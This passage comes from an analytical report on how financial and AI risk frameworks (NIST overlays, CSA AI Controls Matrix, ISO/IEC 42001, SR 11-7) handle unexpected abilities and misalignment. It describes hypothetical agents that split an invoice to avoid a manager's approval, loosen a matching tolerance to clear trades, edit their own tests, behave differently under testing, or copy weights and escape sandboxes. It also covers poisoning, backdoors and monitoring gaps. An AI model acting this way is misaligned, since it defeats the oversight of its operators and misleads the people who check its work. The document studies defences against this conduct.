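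KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) describes the four parts of the framework, to which its author contributed. A questionnaire places a firm at one of four stages of AI adoption. A matrix lists risks and the control objectives that address them, a guidebook explains how to use the matrix, and a reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence for each objective. The 230 objectives follow the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: 81 under Govern, 47 under Map, 59 under Measure and 43 under Manage. The one objective that KPMG prints in full requires a firm to identify the laws that apply to its AI, build them into its policies and check that it continues to comply.

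The number of objectives that apply to a firm depends on its stage. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists 21, 126, 193 and 230 objectives for the four stages. This spares a small credit union a lot of pointless work. But the questionnaire assigns stages based on factors such as business impact, use of outside vendors and data sensitivity, and none of its six dimensions measures how capable the models are. A bank that used a very powerful model only to edit its marketing copy would probably be at the second stage and could leave 104 objectives for later.

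The framework's best provision on unexpected behaviour comes from NIST. KPMG explains that the institute kept NIST's sub-categories and placed its own objectives beneath them. One of those sub-categories calls for regularly identifying and tracking "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", based partly on how a system performs in actual use. A conscientious bank could take this as a reason to explore what its models can do, but keeping a log of incidents and reviewing it every quarter would arguably be enough to satisfy it.

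Singapore has put generative AI and agents in the same guidance as other AI. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), set up a consortium of banks and technology companies called MindForge in 2023. MindForge sorted the risks of generative AI into seven groups: accountability and governance, monitoring and stability, transparency and explainability, fairness and bias, legal and regulatory risk, ethics and impact, and cyber and data security. No group specifically covers a model's unexpected abilities. Such an ability might come under monitoring if it affected the model's results, or under cyber security if an attacker used it.

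In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Controls would cover areas including data, fairness, human oversight, outside vendors, testing and monitoring. Including complexity makes the technology itself part of the rating, though complexity isn't the same as ability.

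### What validators look for

A good test of these rules is the agent from the previous section that cleared mismatched trades by raising the permitted difference between two records. Reviewers following SR 11-7 would probably have caught it. They would have compared a sample of cleared trades with the true positions, run a second method on the same trades, and asked who had changed the setting and why. They wouldn't have needed a theory of misalignment, only independence and the authority to recheck the work. Unfortunately, the agencies excluded agents from SR 26-2, so the current guidance on validation doesn't apply to this one. (The word "misalignment" does appear once in SR 26-2, but it refers to the incentives of staff.)

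SR 11-7 would have been less help with a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. A mortgage model calculates the same answer in a test as in everyday use. A language model can respond to anything in its input, including signs that it is being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted reviewers to be wary of the motives of developers and business staff, but in 2011 they had no reason to expect a model to behave differently during testing.

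Unintended abilities are a bigger gap. SR 11-7 called for tests in scenarios "outside the range of ordinary expectations" to find situations where a model performs poorly. Such tests might show that a programming assistant writes bad code in an obscure language, but not that it can break into a payment system, because an extra ability doesn't count as a fault in validation.

Under the OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster describes it, a bank may document what a system isn't designed to do. Testers could start from that list and try to make the system do each thing on it. Morrison Foerster mentions only the documentation, so the testing would be the bank's own idea. It would also miss any abilities that nobody had thought to list.

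### Should banks leave these tests to developers?

A bank could reasonably object that testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon is the developer's job. Few banks employ the specialists needed for it. The developer has the weights, can test the model before anyone else uses it and can retrain it if the results are bad. If 4,000 banks each ran the same tests on the same model, they would waste a lot of money and probably test it less well than the developer would.

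This is right for catastrophic abilities in general, but the developer doesn't know what the bank has connected the model to. An ability to exploit software may do little harm in an assistant with no network access but a lot in an agent that can reach the payment system. Only the bank can test the model together with the systems it is connected to, and it can do so without the weights. It could build a copy of the payment system with fake accounts, give the agent its usual permissions and a task that is hard to complete honestly, and see what the agent does. That would cost far less than a full set of capability tests and would provide evidence about misaligned behaviour as well as unintended abilities.

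Relying entirely on the developer would also break with banks' own tradition. SR 11-7 applied validation equally to models a bank built and models it bought, and SR 26-2 still recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. Regulators could extend that recommendation to generative models and include the results of the developer's tests for dangerous abilities. A large bank has enough bargaining power to ask for these results, but a small one probably doesn't, so a supervisor might have to obtain them for many banks.

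Another reason for supervisors to get involved is that many banks may depend on the same few models. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted each bank to consider faults that could affect several of its models at once, but no bank can see how many of its competitors use the same vendor. If a widely used model had a dangerous flaw, banks that had each properly validated their own use of it could still all fail on the same day. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that banking regulators are stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

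## What do IT security controls cover when they are applied to AI?

If many banks depend on the same few models, it matters a great deal who has access to those models and what the models can reach. Security specialists have dealt with access for decades, and their controls are more detailed than those in CDMC+AI. Two catalogues of security controls now have AI versions, one from NIST and the other from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes cloud security guidance.

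### How NIST builds an overlay

NIST's overlays for SP 800-53 are a voluntary starting point for organisations that use or develop AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the five situations that the overlays will cover. One is the use of generative AI, such as a language model that staff use to summarise documents. Another is the use of predictive AI, which estimates future outcomes from past data, as when a lender uses it to decide whether to grant a loan. Two more involve AI agents, working alone or in groups. The last is for AI developers, and NIST hopes to link it to AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse risk.

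For a model that screens job applicants, protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability would mean keeping applicants' details from outsiders, preventing anyone from tampering with the scores, and keeping the service running when recruiters need it.

Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) present a four-step method in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*. An organisation picks a use case, assesses its cybersecurity risks, selects and adapts controls to manage them, and then compares these with the controls it already has. Their example is model poisoning, in which somebody deliberately corrupts a model so that it misbehaves or contains a hidden backdoor. They list 11 existing controls that could help, including access limits, protection of stored files, monitoring and supplier checks.

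Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for any software. NIST's concept paper stresses the differences more. NIST writes, in a passage quoted in Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025), that AI brings "risks that are distinct from traditional software". The two views are compatible, since a familiar control can work against a new risk. For example, model poisoning is a fairly new kind of attack, but restricting access to the training files is still a good defence against it.

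The project is running late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline instead and postponed the first drafts to the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June. On 20 October, NIST's project page still listed only the concept paper and the outline. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume on agents is planned last, even though agents can do harm by acting on their own.

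### Least privilege for a hiring model

The outline from NIST (2026) is for predictive AI, and its two examples are a model that forecasts when machinery will fail and one that screens job applicants. NIST assumes the organisation has already implemented the SP 800-53 baseline for systems of moderate importance.

One of the controls in the outline is *least privilege*, the principle that people and software, including AI agents, should have only the access they need for their work. NIST keeps the requirement unchanged and explains how it applies to AI. It suggests giving separate identities to the programs that train the model, the service that runs it and the tools that monitor it, and restricting each to particular datasets, model files and computers.

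For the hiring model, the training program might be allowed to read past applications and hiring decisions but not payroll records. The service that scores new applicants could read the model but not change it. An intruder who took over that service could see applicants' details and perhaps alter some scores, but couldn't retrain the model to favour particular applicants.

The outline contains 11 worked entries like this one. In ten of them, NIST changes only the explanatory discussion. In the other, on vulnerability scanning, it also suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and at intervals the organisation chooses. None of the 11 changes the requirement itself, so an assessor could judge a hiring model against the same wording as a payroll database. The overlay would still add to the moderate baseline, which lacks six of the 11 controls. NIST also lists nearly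 50 other candidate controls and invites readers to propose entirely new ones, so the finished version could add more.

Two entries come closer to covering the model's behaviour. In the entry on impact analysis, NIST lists behaviour among the things to analyse and warns that a minor configuration change can significantly alter it. In the entry on quality metrics, NIST says that organisations shouldn't deploy a model until it meets the metrics they have set, which is stricter than anything in CDMC+AI's published controls. But the effects NIST mentions in the first entry are bias, drift and inaccuracy. The metrics it suggests in the second concern trust in the training data and resilience to known attacks, so a model with an unexpected ability could pass both checks.

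### The AI Controls Matrix

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix, which grew out of its Cloud Controls Matrix. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) covers 18 domains, from audit to the management of laptops and other devices. "Model providers" are companies that develop, train and distribute models, so the matrix already includes guidance for developers. NIST has not yet published such guidance in its overlays.

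The matrix's origins in cloud security are easy to see. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes a control on keeping computers' clocks accurate, which auditors apply to the machines that train models. Accurate clocks matter because investigators can't reconstruct a theft from logs whose timestamps don't match. Some of the adaptation looks hurried, such as the guidance for model providers on secure file formats, which describes the duties of a different kind of company.

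One domain, with 13 controls, covers the security of the model itself. Developers must secure the training process, scan model files for vulnerabilities, document each model, and analyse how attackers might manipulate it. They must also monitor its performance for sudden shifts. An auditor would check whether the developer had set normal ranges for the model's metrics and investigated departures from them.

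The matrix's logging controls are clearer about what it means to track a model's "use" than CDMC+AI's are. Under the matrix, a company logs the content of inputs and outputs, along with details such as the time. The alliance wants auditors to confirm that the logs can help detect safety violations and that investigators can consult them when a model misbehaves. If a customer complained that an assistant had given dangerous advice in March, staff could read what it had written.

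The control on agents is much less detailed. Its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." Auditors check whether a model can act as an agent, what safeguards it has, and whether its documentation explains its limits. They also check that the developer watches for unusual prompts, attempts to override restrictions and spikes in usage. Most of these checks would be more likely to reveal people misusing an agent than an agent doing something that none of its users had requested.

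The alliance has auditors obtain, as evidence, a developer's SOC 2 report if there is one, and confirm that independent audits cover the places where the developer trains and runs its models. A clean report is a reason to trust the computers there, but it reveals little about what the models do.

### Protecting the weights

Security controls suit model weights very well because weights are files, and protecting them doesn't require understanding how the model works. Suppose a developer has a model with 500 gigabytes of weights. Under least privilege, only a handful of accounts can read them. If the weights are encrypted, a thief who steals a disk also needs the key, and under the AI Controls Matrix the developer logs each use of its keys. If the developer also limits the data leaving its network to five gigabytes a day, copying the whole model would take at least 100 days, which gives the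 security team a good chance of noticing.

Other controls detect tampering. The developer calculates a *checksum*, a short code derived from a file's contents, for each saved version of the model. If someone changes even one number in the weights, the checksum will almost certainly change. The matrix requires the developer to compare checksums at least once a year, which would be far too infrequent on its own. But the developer must also sign its models cryptographically and verify the signature whenever a model is transferred or loaded from storage, so a tampered model would fail the check the next time anyone tried to load it.

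Attackers can also extract information without accessing the files, by asking a model carefully chosen questions. In its entry on preventing such leaks, NIST recommends testing for ways to extract training data, and notes that an attacker who already knows part of the data can extract more.

The thief may even be an AI agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary US guidance, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It advises them to pay particular attention to channels through which someone or something could copy a model's weights or run the model unmonitored. A limit on outgoing data works equally well against an employee, a foreign spy and a model, so developers can reuse it without first deciding which threat to worry about.

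A valid signature only shows that the weights haven't changed since the developer signed them. If a model learned during training to tamper with its tests, its signature will still be valid, and encrypting and guarding the weights won't remove that behavior.

### Harm without an attacker

NIST builds its overlays by matching controls to a list of known attacks, which it published in March 2025. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) describes the list as covering attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on attacks on agents and keeps the same basis. Organising security work around attackers is sensible, because a defender who knows what an attacker wants can decide what to protect, but it leaves no obvious place for harm a model does when nobody is attacking it.

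Pillitteri and Vassilev's slides list "Misaligned Objects" as an example risk from generative AI, alongside poisoning and data theft. They don't define the phrase, which may be a slip for "misaligned objectives". They also don't show which controls would address it, but they work through only one risk in detail, so this isn't strong evidence of a gap.

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a *control incident*, in which the AI system is the source. "Control" here means human authority over an agent, not a measure in a catalogue. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that undermine its operator's rules or security measures. If an agent obeys a command that an attacker hid in an email, the agencies don't treat that as the main cause of a control incident, because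 the agent was following instructions, even if they came from the wrong person.

Access controls compare each request with a permission. For example, a company might let an agent pay suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and require a manager's approval for anything larger. The agent has a $20,000 invoice to settle while the manager is away, so it makes four payments of $5,000. The access log would show nothing wrong, because the agent used its own login and kept each payment within its limit, even though it avoided the approval that the rule was meant to require.

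NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting in May where more than 400 people considered harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. NIST now plans to update its main guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

### Treating a model as an insider

A human clerk could also split an invoice, and companies have long had ways to prevent this. Microsoft chief executive Nadella (2026) argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should treat AI models the same way. Without assuming that models are malicious, he reasons that anyone capable who has access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", so the design has to account for this.

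He starts with containment and sets alignment aside. The mechanisms that control what a model can access should sit outside the model, so that it can't bypass or alter them. Every meaningful action should leave a record that the model can't tamper with. Someone else should check the model's work, and an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

Insider controls are the best answer to the objection that security controls assume an outside attacker, because they don't depend on anyone's motives. If the payment system capped each supplier's daily total, it would stop the split invoice whether a dishonest clerk or a misaligned agent had split it. The bank could also have stopped its trade-clearing agent from changing the setting by reserving that permission for someone else.

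Much of ordinary security also carries over to agents in the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA. Its first practice contains ten technical recommendations, such as restricting agents to approved network addresses and building ways to shut them down quickly. Eight of the ten refer to parts of NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework. The recommendation to give agents clear instructions about their task and its limits is the only one that cites no earlier standard, and it relies most on the agent's cooperation.

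Insider controls would handle some of the agencies' examples of control incidents better than others. If an agent tries to make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders or operate machinery in ways its operator forbade, a system outside the agent can refuse the request. An agent might also exploit a weakness left in a system by mistake, in which case the company's defences are weaker than it thinks. Few clerks would know how to find such a weakness, but the agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company that applied the same safeguards to an agent as to a clerk would therefore be underprotected, and it couldn't tell by how much without measuring what the agent can do.

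Some insider controls also work less well on models than on people. Banks often require two employees to approve a large transfer, partly because two people seldom have the same reason to cheat. This control would be weaker with two copies of a model, because they have the same faults. Nadella wants companies to avoid relying on a single model for important outcomes, which would help, although models from different developers may still share some weaknesses.

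Reviewing an agent's work is also harder, because there is too much to read in full and a random sample will usually miss rare harmful actions. A company could have another model read the whole log, but it would then have to trust that model. Nadella warns against using one opaque model to monitor another.

Models are easier to test than employees. Before deploying an agent, a company can put it through the same temptation 10,000 times using a copy of its payment system, which it can't do with a job applicant before hiring them. Nadella calls for continuous testing of the whole system, including failures and edge cases. Such tests could reveal a lot about misalignment, provided the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

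### Who looks for unexpected abilities and misbehaviour?

The security catalogues require a lot of testing, mostly of whether attackers can defeat the system. NIST's list of candidate controls includes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. This can show that a hiring model is easy to attack, but it isn't designed to show whether a model can attack other systems.

The model security controls in the AI Controls Matrix have the same focus. They include exercises in which testers simulate attacks on the model, but they don't require a developer to search for abilities that it never intended. In its guidelines on *sandboxing* (running software in an isolated environment), the Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to compare a developer's inventory with its documentation of the model's capabilities and its public announcements. This would catch a feature that the developer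 had announced but forgotten to secure, but it would miss an ability that the developer hadn't discovered, because that ability wouldn't appear in the documentation or the announcements.

The US agencies recommend testing an agent's restrictions before relying on them. They also recommend having both people and AI systems look for ways around the restrictions, as long as this couldn't harm anything critical. If a model escapes from a sandbox when testers tell it to, its developer learns something important about its abilities, but not whether it would try to escape without being told to. Such tests are therefore more useful for finding unexpected abilities than for finding misalignment.

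The matrix has one promising provision on misalignment. Under its sandboxing guidelines, auditors should evaluate a developer's "alignment testing processes", but the guidelines don't specify what the tests should involve or which results would be unacceptable. A developer could probably satisfy a lenient auditor with a well-written description of its process.

Records of near misses could provide better evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA define a *near miss* as an event that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one, and they recommend agreeing in advance on how to recognise and score them. Suppose an agent in training repeatedly tries to open a password file unrelated to its task, and the system blocks it each time. A security team might close the case because the access control worked. If the developer treats the attempts as near misses, it has a reason to ask why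 the agent made them and whether the next version makes more.

NIST has also tested models for dangerous abilities, though not as part of its control catalogue. According to Pillitteri and Vassilev, by September 2025 its AI centre had completed ten voluntary national security tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI before their release. The centre also helped write the October 2026 guidance on control incidents. NIST could draw on this work in its overlay for AI developers, for instance by adding a control that requires tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release.

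## What does an ISO AI management certificate show about a developer's models?

A developer that wants outsiders to check how it handles AI can hire a certification body to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, without waiting for NIST to finish its overlays. National standards bodies have adopted the standard with little argument. India adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), and Europe's standards bodies approved it without changes in March 2026.

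The original, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), is only partly free to read. The free sample ends partway through clause 6.1.4, on impact assessment. The titles of the 38 controls and the headings of Annex C's list of risk sources are also public. ISO charges for the rest, including Annex B's 25 pages on how to put the controls into practice. A customer who sees a certificate on a developer's website can therefore learn only in outline what the developer had to do to earn it, unless they buy the standard.

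### From scope to risk treatment

Clauses 4 to 10 follow a template that the standard shares with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. They cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Like ISO's other management system standards, the standard requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to it (clause 4.1), but no clause in the free sample requires a developer to determine whether its models have dangerous abilities.

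Under clause 4.3, the company decides which of its activities the management system covers. It must consider its circumstances and the needs of interested parties, and write the scope down.

Clause 6.1.1 requires the company to write its own *risk criteria*, the rules for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The company determines its risks based on each system's domain, application and intended use, and on the company's own context. The clause doesn't list a system's capabilities among these factors.

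In the risk assessment required by clause 6.1.2, the company identifies risks, estimates how each could affect the company, individuals and societies, and judges how likely each is. It then compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks to deal with first. Including harm to societies is a strength, since many companies' risk registers cover only harm to the company. The assessment process must also produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when the company repeats it.

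The company chooses controls for the risks it decides to treat under clause 6.1.3, then compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't left out any it needs. It can also design its own controls or take them from other sources. The *statement of applicability* lists the controls and gives the company's reasons for including or excluding each one. Designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

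Clause 6.1.4 adds an impact assessment, which covers how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies. Dhiman notes that another standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives more detail on this step. ISO and IEC published it in 2025 as guidance, so a company can ignore it and still conform to ISO/IEC 42001.

### The controls and the risk sources

AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024), which matches the standard to a testing framework from Singapore, lists the titles of all the controls in Annex A, which fall into nine groups.

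| Group | Controls | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | An AI policy and regular reviews of it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Roles, and a way for people to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Records of data, tools, computers and staff |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Effects on individuals, groups and society |
| Life cycle | 9 | Requirements, verification and validation, monitoring, event logs |
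| Data | 5 | Development data, acquisition, quality, provenance, preparation |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | User documentation, external reporting, news of incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Responsible use and intended use |
| Third parties | 3 | Suppliers, customers and the division of responsibilities |

Only five of the 38 controls are mainly about data, so the standard focuses much less on data than CDMC+AI does. Life-cycle controls are the largest group, including two on how a system behaves: verification and validation before release, and monitoring afterwards.

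The data controls mostly require documentation. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help* quotes four of them. Three require a company to document how it acquires and selects data, records where the data came from, and prepares the data for use. The fourth, on quality, also requires the company to ensure that the data meets its requirements. But the company sets those requirements itself, since ISO/IEC defined data quality as whether data meets the organisation's own requirements for a specific context. This is reasonable, because a translation model and a hiring model need different data. It also means that the programming assistant from the first section, which learned to exploit security holes from ordinary text about software, could pass every data control.

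Annex C lists objectives a company might set and sources of risk it might consider. It is informative, meaning that companies don't have to follow it. The contents page of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), shows 11 objectives, among them safety, fairness, privacy, and the availability and quality of training and test data. The seven risk sources are:

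- a complicated operating environment
- systems whose workings are hard to see or explain
- the degree of automation
- machine learning itself
- hardware faults
- problems at any stage of a system's life
- immature technology

An unexpected ability could go under machine learning, and an agent that got around its limits could go under automation, but neither has its own heading. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute (ANSI), gives the same objectives and risk sources for a risk standard that came out ten months before the management standard.

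### Two meanings of risk

Whether a developer's risk assessment catches a dangerous model depends partly on how the developer defines risk. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. If a coding model is unexpectedly good at finding security holes, that counts as a risk even if the only consequence is a profitable new product for security companies.

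ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), covers only the probability and severity of harm, meaning injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. It does not cover a company's failure to meet its sales targets.

Whether a developer counts only its own losses or the harm to everyone can change its decision to release a model. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its new model will help someone carry out an attack that does $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. If the developer would have to pay only $500 million of the damage, its own expected loss is $5 million. Delaying the model for more tests and repairs would cost $20 million. A developer whose only objective was profit would release the model at once, because even a delay that removed the whole risk would save it only $5 million. If the developer counted harm to everyone, the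 delay would be worthwhile as long as it removed more than a fifth of the risk.

ISO/IEC 42001 falls between the two. It defines risk as "effect of uncertainty", without mentioning objectives, but clause 6.1.2 requires the company to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives. A note lets each organisation adopt the view of risk that suits its context and mentions Guide 51 as one option. The developer in the example would have to consider the consequences for society, so the $10 billion ought to appear in its records. It could still write criteria that allowed it to accept the risk.

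Guide 51 is stricter on this point, at least in principle. It defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", not on the company's appetite for risk. It also says that designers should first remove the hazard, then add guards, and only then rely on instructions to users. For the programming assistant, the developer would first try to train the ability to write attacks out of the model, then add a filter that blocks suspicious requests, before relying on terms of service that forbid hacking. The freely available part of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't rank safety measures in this way.

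According to ISO/IEC Guide 51, the committee drafting a safety standard can assess specific, known hazards itself or leave each company to assess the hazards it identifies. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the assessment to the company. Guide 51 also recommends that standards include guidance on checking whether safety measures work, for example through test methods.

Guide 51 wouldn't solve the whole problem. It describes "safe" as protected from recognised hazards, which leaves out hazardous abilities that nobody has looked for. It bases foreseeable misuse on "readily predictable human behaviour", which covers a customer who asks for help with a break-in but not a model that tampers with its own tests. Developers would have to treat such tampering as a hazard in the product itself, like a brake that sometimes fails.

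ISO/IEC 42001 refers companies to ISO/IEC 23894, the AI version of ISO 31000, but much of the adaptation is thin. In the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), eight of the 12 subclauses on the framework for managing risk only refer the reader to ISO 31000. Other parts of the standard add some useful guidance. Companies should keep an inventory of where they develop or use AI, and developers should keep track of the further uses people find for their systems. They should give particular attention to project-level risks, because some AI technologies are unpredictable. Under the section on continual improvement, companies should consider "previously unknown risks" and stay aware of new AI research.

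A developer that followed this last piece of advice would read about dangerous abilities in other companies' models and might well test its own. But the guidance contains only recommendations, and ISO/IEC 42001 cites it only in notes. CEN-CENELEC also warns, correctly, that the two meanings of risk often cause confusion, but the warning doesn't specify which one a developer should use.

### A dangerous ability enters the process

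Suppose the company behind the programming assistant applies for a certificate, and nobody there knows that the model can break into other people's systems. The audit might never cover that ability. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that the certified organisation can be a single department. If the company certified only the department that runs the assistant for customers, the team that trained the model could be outside the audit's scope.

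If training is in scope, staff could next identify hacking as a risk during the risk assessment. They start from the model's intended use, which is to help people write programs, so they would probably list faulty code, leaked passwords and copied code that breaches a licence. They are more likely to identify hacking in the impact assessment, because there they have to consider foreseeable misuse, and the use of a coding model for attacks is easy to foresee.

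A developer assessing the risks of its AI assistant might note that a user could ask for help with a cyberattack. The developer must then judge how bad this would be, which depends on how good the model is at attacking. One team might have the model attack a dummy network for a week and measure how far it gets. Another might rate the danger as low because the assistant usually refuses such requests. Both would have completed the assessment, though a strict auditor could ask the second team how it knew its result was valid.

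Verification and validation might reveal the model's hacking ability later. Verification normally checks a system against its written requirements, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. The company writes the requirements under another control. They could set a maximum success rate in hacking exercises, which somebody would then have to run, but if they cover only the speed and accuracy of the code the model writes, it can pass without a hacking test.

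After release, the company has to monitor the assistant. Suppose a customer discovers that the model can hack and reports it. The company could treat its failure to find this first as a fault in its process, look for the cause and add a hacking test for its next model. Learning from mistakes in this way is the main attraction of a management system, and it works well when the harm from the first mistake is tolerable.

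The public clauses and control titles of ISO/IEC 42001 don't require anyone to test for unintended abilities, though they give a careful company several occasions to do so. Ziosi and colleagues consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities vary with the prompt, the tools connected to the model and the systems around it. The published clauses offer little help to a company that wants to do this testing properly.

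The standard offers even less on misalignment. If the assistant had learned to pass its tests by editing them, the validation records would show excellent results. The event logs might contain the edits, but someone would need a reason to look for them. The most relevant passage in the free sample is a remark in the introduction that systems that keep learning can change their behaviour during use and need special consideration. That doesn't cover this case, because the assistant would have learned to edit its tests in training, before anyone used it. No public clause requires developers to test the model in a situation where it could gain by cheating, or to record whether it did.

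Suppose instead that the company tests the model, finds the ability, and compares the result with its criteria. One developer's criteria might forbid releasing any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help. A competitor's might allow any release with an expected cost to the company below $10 million. The first developer would hold its model back, while the second might release a very similar one. Both could be certified because, as Dhiman rightly says, the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

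### What the auditor examines

A full certification has two stages. In the first, auditors mostly read documents to see whether the company is ready. In the second, they check that the company does what the documents describe. They might pick one entry from the risk register, such as leaked customer code, and trace it to the chosen control, the test that control requires, and the manager who approved the remaining risk. They would ask that manager to explain the decision.

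The certification body Schellman similarly says that a company must document and carry out a process that measures its AI risks and their consequences for the company, individuals and society, and must compare them with its criteria. Auditors would record a nonconformity if the company had promised to repeat the assessment before every release but skipped it for one. They would have much less to object to if the company had done the assessment, found a serious risk and accepted it under its own criteria.

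Auditors assess the management system and don't have to run the model. According to AIQI Consortium, technical experts may help them judge whether a company has met evaluation criteria. The consortium also thinks a new company may be able to earn a certificate before its business is fully operational, provided its procedures are in place. A start-up could therefore hold an AI management certificate before releasing a model.

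ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what their auditors must know. This should make it harder for a firm that has only audited office security to certify an AI developer after brief training. But it can't make audits stricter than the standard they audit against, so even an auditor who fully understood dangerous abilities would still have to judge the developer by the developer's own criteria.

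Several large developers have certificates. Amazon's cloud division, for example, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four services: Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers; Q Business, a workplace assistant; and two tools, for reading scanned documents and transcribing speech. A customer can learn something from the certificate about how Amazon runs Bedrock, but not much about how another company trained a model offered there.

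Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system. It mentioned policies for responsible development, testing and monitoring, transparency, and oversight roles. This scope is broader than a list of products and closer to the work in which dangerous abilities arise. Microsoft's certificate the same year covered its 365 Copilot assistants. In these announcements, the companies named services and processes but did not state how much risk they were willing to accept. A reader could conclude that each company had a working system for making decisions about AI, but not that any particular model was safe.

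### Does certification change what companies do?

Certification might make companies behave better even if the certificate shows little about their models. There is little evidence on this for ISO/IEC 42001, but researchers have spent years studying the older standards that use the same template.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving companies, adopters had faster growth in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to adopt the standard. Even if adoption caused these differences, the results suggest that a quality system helps most with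 what the company already wants, such as sales, and only a little with harms the standard doesn't address.

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a closer parallel because pollution mostly hurts people outside the company. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords*, the pair's second paper that year, covered more than 3,000 facilities classed as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers adjusted for each facility's record and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join. They suggest that the standard's reputation gave companies a reason to take costly steps they wouldn't have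 taken alone.

This is the best evidence for certification, and it shows that a standard about process can change results. But averages hide large differences among certified facilities. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that some facilities put ISO 14001 into practice much more thoroughly than others, and that the more thorough ones had better environmental performance. Both groups had the same certificate, so an outsider couldn't use it to tell them apart.

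It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI. Government inspectors visited the facilities in Potoski and Prakash's studies, and ISO 14001 helped those facilities meet numerical limits set by law. A developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 may face no outside limits on its models' abilities, in which case a better process would only help it meet limits it set itself. The ISO 14001 findings probably apply best to common problems that a company can count, such as leaked personal data or wrong answers to customers.

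They apply least well to rare disasters, and further research may not settle the question. If certification halved a developer's yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%, a study following 50 certified and 50 uncertified developers for five years would record, on average, two or three incidents in the first group and five in the second. A difference that small could easily arise by chance, and there are fewer than 100 frontier developers to study.

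*Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, a British Standards Institution post by Adams about early adopters, is the closest thing to a study of the standard itself. It gives no number of companies and has no comparison group, and the institution sells both standards and certification. The post still shows which risks companies named when they were free to choose their own: bias, explainability, blind trust in outputs, hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), intellectual property, and staff pasting confidential material into chatbots. Nobody seems to have mentioned dangerous abilities or misalignment. This isn't surprising, since most of these companies probably used AI instead of developing it, but it shows that the process doesn't by itself lead people to such risks.

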